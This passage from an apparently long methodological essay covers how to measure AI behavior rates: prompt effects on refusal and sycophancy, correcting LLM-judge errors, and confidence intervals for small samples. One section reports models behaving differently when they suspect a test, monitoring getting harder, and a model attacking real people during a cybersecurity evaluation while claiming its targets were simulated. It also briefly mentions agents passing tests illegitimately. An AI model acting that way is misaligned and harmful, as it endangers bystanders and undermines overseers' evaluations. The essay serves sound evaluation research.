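The small effect of prompts on d′ is an average over models, and a prompt could still matter for one of them. Gupta and Tanwisuth fitted a statistical model in which each prompt family has the same effect on every language model. If a family helps one model discriminate and hurts another, the two effects cancel and the difference counts as unexplained variation. They found that the differences in d′ varied in direction between models. To learn whether a prompt improves discrimination in a particular model, a developer would have to test that model.

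The models may have refused more with clearer prompts because those prompts brought up refusal, and clarity itself may have had little effect. As the prompts became clearer, the average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 and then to 0.363, while d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). But in the families about answering, clarifying and evidence, none of the vague prompts mentions refusal, while two of the three clearest prompts in each family do, mostly with an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests.

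The frontier models' results are much less certain than those of the other models. All 13 models shared only 28 requests, eight of them unsafe, so a different response to one unsafe request changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini had the highest d′, 4.08, but this comes from a small set of requests that may have been easier than the full 850. When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on the 28 shared requests, prompt family still affected the criterion (0.215) more than discriminability (0.060). This supports the general pattern across the 13 models, but not a ranking of the frontier models or a precise estimate for any of them.

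Refusal was only one of six behaviors that the judge could assign. For each behavior, Gupta and Tanwisuth compared its rate under the prompts that aimed at it with its rate under all other prompts, across 2.4 million answers:

| Behavior | Rate under other prompts | Rate under matching prompts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for clarification | 32.3% | 47.4% | 15.1 |
| Following higher-ranking instructions | 1.3% | 9.1% | 7.8 |
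| Complying | 43.0% | 49.0% | 6.0 |
| Refusing | 15.5% | 20.8% | 5.3 |
| Offering safe help | 2.8% | 6.8% | 4.0 |
| Treating outside text as data only | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.7 |

Every prompt family raised the rate of the behavior it asked for, but none raised it to even half of the answers. This is partly desirable, since a model told to refuse unsafe requests should still answer safe ones. The 15-point rise in caveats in the invented study would equal the largest of these six effects.

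The measured rates of the rarer behaviors are the least reliable. One person labeled 105 answers from the frontier models without seeing the judge's labels. The judge agreed on 18 of the 21 answers that the person labeled refusals, but on only five of the 27 that the person labeled safe help. The rise from 2.8% to 6.8% therefore depends heavily on what the judge counted as safe help.

The distinction between discriminability and criterion also applies to caveats. A cautious prompt that raises the overall caveat rate to 40% may lead the model to add caveats where they are useful, or to add them whether or not they are useful. To find out which, the evaluator would have to decide in advance which tasks call for a caveat, then compute the rate separately for those tasks and for the rest.

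### Users who want agreement

Users rarely describe a quarrel neutrally. They mention that they are upset, that their friends agree with them or that they want to hear they were right. A model can respond with a kinder tone, but its verdict should usually stay the same because these details don't change the facts of the quarrel.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested whether it is. They used three datasets from an existing benchmark of sycophancy:

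- Statements: 3,777 sentences with an unsupported assumption, such as a claim to know why somebody went silent. Agreeing with the statement counts as sycophantic.
- Verdicts: posts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Telling the writer that they were not in the wrong counts as sycophantic.
- Advice: 3,027 open questions about personal and moral problems. A language model judged whether each answer uncritically endorsed the user's view.

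Nine open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered every item under eight prompts. One prompt was neutral. Six added a line in which the user sounded certain, hedged, asked for reassurance, said other people agreed, expressed distress or said some people disagreed. The eighth asked for an independent judgment.

The Sycophancy Prompt Sensitivity Score measures how often the label changes between prompts. For each item, it takes every pair of prompts and calculates the share of pairs in which one answer was sycophantic and the other was not. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, so if m of the eight answers were sycophantic, the item's score is

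score = m (8 − m) / 28

An item with eight matching answers scores 0. If one answer differs, the score is 7/28 = 0.25, and an even split gives the maximum of 16/28 = 0.57. A model's score is the average over all items.

A model can have a low sensitivity score because it is sycophantic whatever the user adds. Llama-3.1-8B was sycophantic in 67% of its advice under the neutral prompt, but its sensitivity score on advice was only 0.124. Llama-3.2-3B agreed with 50% of the statements under the neutral prompt and had a sensitivity score of 0.234, close to what it would get if one answer in eight differed on every statement. Across the nine models, Huang and colleagues found that advice was generally sycophantic whatever the user added, while several models changed their answers most on the statements.

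The score also includes ordinary chance variation. A model that gave a sycophantic answer at random 10% of the time, regardless of the prompt, would have an expected score of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Because the score ignores direction, it treats a prompt that makes a model more independent the same as one that makes it more compliant. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, argue that studies of prompts should report direction as well as size. When they test models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, they measure both how many examples change label and how much more often the model picks the label that the prompt emphasizes.

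Huang and colleagues report changes with a direction too. For a subset of the statements and verdicts, they also reworded three of the added lines in two ways each. The table gives the change in the sycophancy rate from the neutral prompt, in percentage points:

| Dataset and added line | Original wording | Average of two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Statements, asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 |
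| Statements, expresses distress | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Statements, asks for independent judgment | −19.6 | −18.2 |
| Verdicts, asks for reassurance | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Verdicts, expresses distress | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Verdicts, asks for independent judgment | −4.2 | −2.9 |

In this small check, a plea for reassurance moved the rate by 15 to 22 points, while rewording a line changed its effect by at most 2.6 points. Two paraphrases may differ more from each other than their average suggests, but the information in the plea clearly mattered more than its phrasing.

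The size of an effect also depends on the dataset. Asking for independent judgment lowered sycophancy by about 20 points on the statements but only 4 on the forum posts. A developer who tested the request only on the statements would greatly overestimate its effect on the forum posts.

### When the comparison depends on the neutral question

All of these changes start from a neutral prompt that evaluators have to choose, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter. Parikh gave 106 models 20 everyday decisions between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat. Models had to answer yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options in each pair so that a model's preference for one of them would cancel out. Each question had a neutral version ("Is Luna the better choice?"), a version that ended in a confident "right?" and a version that ended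 in a tentative "maybe?".

Parikh repeated this with three wordings. These are the average shares of answers that agreed:

| Wording of the neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same question, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Models agreed more with the tentative user than with the confident one under every wording, by 21 to 30 points, and at least 102 models showed this pattern each time. Part of the gap may come from the meaning of "maybe", since a model can accept without contradiction that either name might be the better one. The gap was smallest, but still 21 points, for "Should I go with Luna?", where that reading is less natural.

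The effect of "right?" compared with the neutral question was much less stable. Under the first wording, 35 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?" and eight agreed significantly more. When the prompt named both options, 14 agreed significantly less and 12 significantly more. With "Should I go with Luna?" as the neutral question, 81 agreed significantly less and none significantly more. Depending on the wording, a researcher who tested only one could conclude that most models resist leading questions or that they hardly react to them.

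Most of this difference comes from the neutral answers. When a change of wording raised a model's agreement with the neutral question by 10 points, its agreement with the "right?" version rose by only about 6, so the effect of the tag became about 4 points more negative. A low starting rate also limits how far the tag can lower agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 59% of the neutral questions of the form "Should I go with Luna?" and with 8% once the user added "right?", a fall of 51 points. When the prompt named both options, it agreed with 2% of the neutral questions, so the tag could lower agreement by at most 2 points.

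The three neutral questions also show that it can be hard to tell a paraphrase from a change of meaning. A person might use "Is Luna the better choice?" and "Should I go with Luna?" interchangeably, yet the models' average agreement differed by 23 points between them. The questions are not quite equivalent, because both names could be good enough to go with, but only one can be better. An evaluator who treated them as paraphrases would count the whole difference as model inconsistency, when it partly comes from the difference in meaning.

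Differences between models were more consistent across wordings than the size or sign of the effect. The models' tag effects under the first wording had a correlation of 0.79 with their effects after both options were named, and 0.56 with their effects for "Should I go with Luna?". Trends over time were less consistent. Under the first wording, the tag tended to lower agreement more in newer models than in older ones from the same developer. In the GPT series, for example, it raised agreement by 4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but lowered it by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. For "Should I go with Luna?", release order did not predict the effect.

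The newer models resist "right?", but they do not generally resist pressure to agree. When users stated their preference outright ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 points on average and went up in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less with the "right?" tag and 48 points more with the stated decision. An evaluator who tested only one of these wordings would judge the model either resistant to users' wishes or highly sycophantic, depending on which one they chose.

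An evaluation can compare two opposite cues directly, so that it doesn't need to choose a neutral question. Parikh's comparison of "maybe?" with "right?" does this, as does the SWAY score with its opposite nudges. Such a comparison shows how much the user's manner affects the answer, but not which version is closer to what the model would have said without either cue.

### Setups that look like tests

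A setup can also unintentionally suggest to a model that it is being tested, for example through an invented company, an implausibly convenient password or an unusually tidy dilemma. If the model then behaves more carefully, the measured rate may not match the rate in ordinary use.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates two things that reports easily run together. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize a test. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes that it is in one. A model could recognize every test and still act as it always does, in which case its measured rates would be sound. A model that seldom recognized tests but changed its behavior completely when it did would be a bigger problem.

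We can therefore learn little about how far a rate is off from counts of recognition alone. Anthropic examined audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behavior. The measured rate of a yes-or-no property would be off by 43 percentage points if awareness changed the property in the same direction in all of those transcripts, and would not be off at all if the changes cancelled out or affected only unrelated choices.

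Evaluators often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but that reasoning may become a less reliable guide. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitoring is usually done by another model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. If models put less of their reasoning into words, an evaluator who finds fewer mentions of a test can't tell whether the models suspect tests less often or mention their suspicions less often.

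When a model writes that it suspects it is in a simulation, that suspicion may not be the reason for its behavior. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In those cases, a belief that nobody could get hurt does not explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

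Comparing the answers in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't won't show whether suspicion of a test changes the answers either. Suppose a model adds a caveat to 50% of the answers that mention a test and to 30% of the others. The suspicion may have caused the extra caveats, but questions about medicines and explosives may invite both suspicion and caveats, which could produce the 20-point gap even if suspicion had no effect. To measure the effect, an evaluator has to vary the suspicion while keeping the tasks the same, for instance by giving the model each task once with the signs of a test and once with as many of them removed as possible. The difference in the property rate then estimates the effect of those signs, provided that removing them changes nothing else the model would reasonably respond to.

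## How much of the variation comes from the way the property is counted?

In the invented study, the number of caveats rose from five under the plain setup to eight under the cautious one. Those counts come from a detector, which can make mistakes. If it makes the same mistakes under both setups, both counts are wrong, but a real rise still shows up. But if the cautious prompt makes the model write in a style that the detector often mistakes for a caveat, some or all of the rise may be detector error.

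### How rules, judges and people make mistakes

Keyword rules look for fixed phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They take little compute and always give the same result, but they miss refusals worded differently. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares a common list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. People found 94 refusals. The list caught 53 of them and wrongly flagged four other answers, which would give a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of 47%. Most of the refusals it missed were indirect. A judge trained to recognize refusals caught 87 and wrongly flagged 13 other answers, which gives a rate of 50%.

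Keyword rules can work well on some tasks. *UAQFact* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable factual questions, reports strong agreement between word matching and human labels on 3,600 answers. Other properties are harder to match. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a study of how often chatbots recommend brands, notes that a rule can confuse a brand name with an ordinary word or miss a recommendation outside a list. A judge can mistake a negative mention for an endorsement.

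A judge can agree with people on a high percentage of answers without being a good judge. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge and human labelers agreed on one feature of refusals in 96% of 77 answers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.65. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If 4% of answers have a feature, a judge that never reports it agrees with people 96% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

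Human labels are the usual standard, but people also disagree with each other. For *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three researchers labeled 50 answers and compared their majority labels with those of a panel of automated judges. The labels differed on five answers, and the researchers had split two to one on all five. For borderline answers like these, a clearer definition of refusal may help more than a better judge.

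### Correcting for a detector's errors

For a yes-or-no property, sensitivity is the share of answers with the property that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of answers without it that the detector leaves unflagged. The phrase list for refusals had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 93% and 88% for the trained judge. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge had a sensitivity of 86% for refusals but only 19% for offers of safe help.

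Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain a caveat, both to factual questions and to requests for advice. A judge has a sensitivity of 90% in both categories. Its specificity is 95% for factual questions but 80% for advice, where ordinary sentences often resemble caveats. With 1,000 answers in each category, the judge would flag these:

| | Factual questions | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a caveat that the judge flags | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
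| Answers without a caveat that the judge flags | 45 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Observed rate | 13.5% | 27% |

The observed rate for advice is twice as high, although the model adds caveats equally often in both categories. When a property is rare, specificity strongly affects the observed rate because most answers lack the property and could be wrongly counted as having it.

To undo the error, write p for the true rate. The observed rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

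observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For factual questions this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%. For advice it is (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%.

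Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges. The paper shows that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. The trained refusal judge was only 3 points off when 47% of answers were refusals, but with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would report about 20% on a set where the true rate was 10%.

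The same errors could change the result of the invented study. If a judge had counted the caveats with 90% sensitivity, and with 95% specificity under the plain setup but 80% under the cautious one, the corrected rates would be 24% and 29%, and the rise would shrink from 15 points to 5. With 80% specificity under both setups, the corrected rates would be 7% and 29%, and the rise would grow to 21 points.

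The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, called Youden's J, is close to zero. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags answers equally often whether or not they have the property. A 1-point error in the observed rate becomes a 1.2-point error in the corrected rate when J is 0.85, and a 10-point error when J is 0.1. Errors in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity are magnified in the same way, and the corrected rate can fall below 0% or exceed 100%.

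Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's J can vary greatly between subjects and between the models it evaluates. Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to benchmark questions. Its J was 0.40 on Gemma's math answers, 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers, and 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers.

These differences reversed the comparison between the models. Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both models with one shared estimate of sensitivity and specificity, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points behind). With separate estimates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful.

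### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether scoring methods caused the large changes in accuracy that earlier studies had found when they reworded prompts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules, where a benchmark had them, and with a judge that compared each answer with the correct one.

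The largest change was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark. Under the usual rule, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, but 12 values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the correct figure may be 0.017. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent with the judge, as the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

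The usual rule for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options, rather than scoring a written answer. Hua and colleagues therefore changed both what they scored and how they scored it, so the drop from 0.28 to 0.005 does not measure the effect of replacing word matching with a judge. A well-designed rule can also be as stable as a judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule could recognize equivalent expressions, and its results varied about as little as the judge's.

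Some changes in individual answers did not show up in the averages. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, the 12 answers were all correct or all incorrect for 86% of the questions. The figure was only 52% on GPQA Diamond, another multiple-choice benchmark, and 73% across the six benchmarks combined. The choice of judge can matter too. The standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own.

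These results may not apply to property rates such as the share of answers with a caveat. Hua and colleagues scored only correctness, and their judge had a reference answer that stayed the same under every template. There is no such reference for caveats, and a new prompt may change whether the model includes a caveat. A better detector should remove differences that come from the form of an answer but keep differences in its content.

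Scoring could still make a property's rate appear to change with the prompt when it doesn't. If one prompt led a model to refuse with "I cannot" and another led it to refuse indirectly, the phrase list would detect fewer refusals under the second prompt even if the model refused just as often. But Gupta and Tanwisuth's results show that using a judge does not remove every prompt effect. Hua and colleagues' study is a good reason to check the detector before attributing a large rewording effect to the model, but it does not show that property rates are stable.

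### False findings from judges that agree with people

Researchers often compare an LLM judge with people on a small sample, find good agreement and then analyze the judge's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how this can produce a false finding. Its example uses 860 real essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47, meaning that differences at least this large would occur 47% of the time if no real difference existed).

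Six judges scored the same essays, and their average score had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters on a random sample, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. But the judges' scores differed between topics (p = 0.00019). On a five-point scale, the judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points higher than the raters did, and essays about distance learning 0.06 points lower. With hundreds of essays, a statistical test can detect such small but consistent errors. After Arawjo corrected the scores using 30 human-rated essays per topic, the p-value rose to 0.31.

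Higher agreement does not necessarily lower the risk of a false finding. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, false findings were most frequent when several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90. This may be because a small bias is easier to detect when a judge makes little random error. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa did reduce the risk. But with a strongly biased judge and a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of tests still found a difference where none existed, compared with the intended 5%.

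Judge errors can also hide a real effect. In another of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated data, a prompt for plain writing improved answers by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but also made them shorter. The judge gave higher scores to long answers, so its scores showed almost no difference. The corrected estimate was a 1.4-point improvement. Judge errors might instead create a false effect if a cautious system prompt makes answers longer and the judge is more likely to report a caveat in a long answer.

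### How prediction-powered inference works

Arawjo's correction is a form of prediction-powered inference, which combines many judge labels with a small random sample of human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe how it works for a yes-or-no property. Take 2,200 answers from one setup, with the error rates of the advice example above:

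1. The evaluator picks 200 answers at random, and people label them.
2. The judge labels all 2,200 and flags 27% of the 2,000 that people have not labeled.
3. For each of the 200 answers, the evaluator subtracts the human label from the judge's label. A false alarm gives 1, a miss gives −1 and agreement gives 0. With 36 false alarms and two misses, the average error is (36 − 2) / 200 = 17 points.
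4. The evaluator subtracts the average error from the judge's rate, which gives 27% − 17% = 10%.
5. The standard error combines the uncertainty in the judge's rate with the uncertainty in the average error. Here it is 3.0 points.

In the hand-checked sample from the mental health audit by Flathers and colleagues, the judge found advice to consult a professional 11 percentage points more often than the human coders did. If that sample was random, the judge's overall rate of 85% should be corrected to 74%.

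To compare two setups, the evaluator corrects each setup's rate with its own human labels, then subtracts one corrected rate from the other. If both setups use the same tasks, people should label the same tasks under both.

The basic method can be less precise than ignoring the judge. In the example, people found caveats in 20 of the 200 answers, and that 10% has a standard error of only 2.1 points. A refinement called PPI++ addresses this by giving the judge a weight w:

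corrected rate = human rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. The evaluator estimates the weight that makes the variance smallest. The standard errors below follow from the formulas of Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues for a true rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 90%, 200 answers with human labels and 2,000 without:

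| Method | Standard error, specificity 95% | Standard error, specificity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1.5 | 1.9 |

With the better judge, PPI++ is about as precise as 400 human labels alone. With the worse judge, 2,000 extra judge labels add very little precision. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human labels, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. In the table, the better judge would have 0.56 and the worse judge 0.22.

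The sensitivity and specificity formula is more useful than prediction-powered inference when the human labels come from a different set of answers. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains valid if the property is more common in one set than in the other, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs human labels for a random sample of the answers under study. The evaluator also can't use that sample to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then make fewer errors on it than on the other answers.

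PPI++ can still be inaccurate when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen, but it estimated the difference at 14.9 points, and its 95% interval (5.9 to 23.7) did not include the true difference of 4.8.

### How much judges disagree

Without human labels, the result depends on which model does the scoring. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models from different companies the same instructions for scoring 1,946 earnings calls on measures such as sentiment and political risk. The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.52 and was highest for sentiment, at 0.85.

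For political risk, two models scored more than 99% of the calls exactly zero, while the other five found some risk in 12% to 42% of them. An evaluator who used one model to count calls with political risk could therefore report a rate anywhere from nearly zero to 42%, depending on the model. In one call, managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model and Alibaba's Qwen both mentioned the discussion, but OpenAI's model counted it as political risk and gave a score of 0.75, while Qwen gave a score of 0.

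More explicit rules did not make the models agree. When Boustanifar and Mansouri asked the models to count specific items, such as names, dates and amounts of money, the median count per call ranged from 12 for one model to 100 for another. Newer models disagreed less, but the gap was still substantial. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which model was most accurate.

The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small, older OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same task. In a smaller test, replacing the instruction with an equivalent one changed the most common verdict in 25% of cases. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so judges would probably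 be more consistent when one answer is clearly better.

To separate the effect of wording from this random variation, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran 25 judges twice on each of two equivalent instructions. They compared how often verdicts changed between the two instructions with how often they changed when the same instruction was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement by more than random variation did in all four types of task, and reduced it most when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Replacing a rigid rule with a judge, as Hua and colleagues did, can therefore add a new source of prompt sensitivity.

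A change to the judge's prompt can have opposite effects on different judges. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested nine ways of instructing four judges, mostly on human-written reference texts in 27 languages. Giving the instructions in the language of the text instead of English raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Gemma's scores under the basic English instructions were unusually low, which may explain much of the increase.

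Across all the scores, the judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance and the type of instruction for 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from the interaction between them, meaning that the effect of an instruction depended on the judge. These were ratings of quality, so the percentages may not apply to caveats or refusals. But an evaluator who finds a good prompt for one judge should test it again before using it with another.

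### Checking the detector by hand

To check whether the detector is distorting a comparison, an evaluator can hand-label a random sample of answers from every category and setup. Before drawing the sample, the evaluator should write down what counts as the property, with examples of borderline cases, and finish adjusting the detector using other answers.

The labelers should not know which setup produced an answer, since someone who expects more caveats from a cautious prompt may find more of them. The evaluator can shuffle the answers and hide the system prompt and the judge's labels. The labelers for *Refusal-Gated Decoding* saw only the user's prompts and the answers, and each labeler saw them in a different random order. If an answer mentions its instructions, the evaluator can also remove that sentence, unless it is part of the property being counted.

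Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison. If every combination of category and setup counts as a condition, a study with five categories and two setups needs at least 300 labels. The evaluator then counts the judge's false alarms and misses in each combination. If the judge makes many more false alarms under one setup than under the other, its raw rates cannot be compared fairly between the two.

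With thirty labels, an evaluator can detect only large differences in errors. If 10% of answers truly contain a caveat, only about three of the thirty will have one, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require estimating sensitivity and specificity separately, but its interval will be wide with so few labels. The evaluator can label more answers in the combinations that matter most.

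The invented study has only 40 answers, so the evaluator can label all of them by hand and doesn't need a judge.

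## How uncertain is a percentage from a small set of tasks?

Suppose the evaluator in the invented study checked every answer by hand and made no mistakes. Five of the 20 answers under the plain setup contain a caveat, but the rate across all similar tasks could still be 15% or 45%.

The textbook 95% confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well for large sets of tasks but is often too narrow for small ones.

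### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. If chance makes the observed rate too close to 0% or 100%, the standard error comes out too small. If none of the 20 answers contains a caveat, the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 20) = 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 answers can't prove that the model never adds caveats. The standard error is also 0 if all 20 answers contain a caveat.

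This is common when a property is rare. If the true rate is 5%, a set of 20 answers has a 36% chance of containing no caveats, in which case the interval misses the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in only 64% of studies, a figure known as its coverage.

The interval can also include impossible values. If one of 20 answers contains a caveat, the interval runs from −5% to 15%. An evaluator can cut it off at zero, but the upper end will still be too low.

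In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both faults when they calculated textbook intervals for real results. Their examples include a 20-question test in which models spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one for each letter, and a mathematics contest with 15 problems. The textbook interval depends on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Fifteen or 20 yes-or-no results may be too few for the approximation to hold.

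### The Wilson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. A possible rate θ belongs in the interval if the observed rate p lies within 1.96 of its standard errors:

|p − θ| ≤ z √( θ(1 − θ) / n ), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

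( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 5 of 20, the interval is (0.25 + 0.096 ± 0.213) / 1.192, or 11% to 47%. The observed 25% is 1.96 standard errors from each endpoint when the standard error is calculated with that endpoint as the true rate. The standard error is 7.0 percentage points at 11% and 11.2 points at 47%, so the interval extends 14 points below the observed rate and 22 points above it.

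Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the center of the Wilson interval as the rate after adding about four imaginary answers, half of them with the property. For 5 of 20, this moves the center from 25% to 29%. The Agresti-Coull interval is a simpler version that adds exactly two answers with the property and two without, then applies the textbook formula. This turns 5 of 20 into 7 of 24 and gives an interval of 11% to 47%, the same as the Wilson interval after rounding.

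The Beta interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with an assumption about how plausible each true rate is and updates it with the data. The usual starting assumption is that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. If S of N answers have the property, the updated plausibilities follow a Beta distribution:

θ ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution, which statistical software can calculate. For 5 of 20, the distribution is Beta(6, 16) and the interval is again 11% to 47%. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. For the Wilson interval, 95% instead means that, over many studies, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

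| Answers with a caveat | Textbook | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0.1% to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 1% to 24% |
| 5 of 20 (plain setup) | 6% to 44% | 11% to 47% | 11% to 47% |
| 8 of 20 (cautious setup) | 19% to 61% | 22% to 61% | 22% to 62% |

The Wilson and Beta intervals are almost the same here, so either works. Both are designed to contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, but this can be slightly lower for a particular true rate. For example, with 20 tasks and a true rate of 5%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time. An evaluator who needs at least 95% at every rate can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider (9% to 49% for 5 of 20).

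### When the count is zero

None of the four code answers under the plain setup contains a caveat. If the model adds caveats to a share θ of its answers to such tasks, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for θ gives an upper bound on the true rate:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four answers the upper bound is 53%, so the model could add caveats to half of its code answers and still show none in a sample of four. For 20 answers the bound is 14%. These bounds are one-sided and put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The two-sided intervals in the table reach 16% for 0 of 20 because they reserve half of that risk for the lower end.

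For larger sets, 3/n approximates the one-sided bound well, so an evaluator needs about 300 answers without a caveat to establish that the true rate of caveats is below 1%. An evaluator who reports that a model "never" did something should therefore also report how many answers they checked.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which studies how often AI agents pass tests without legitimately solving the task, reports Wilson intervals because many of its task groups are small and have observed rates close to zero.

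Percentages from small categories are also very uncertain when the count is not zero. Three of the four advice answers contain a caveat, and the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 30% to 95%.

### How the intervals perform in simulations

In a simulation, researchers choose the true rate, so they can check how often an interval contains it. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), for a total of 80,000 sets. They then repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

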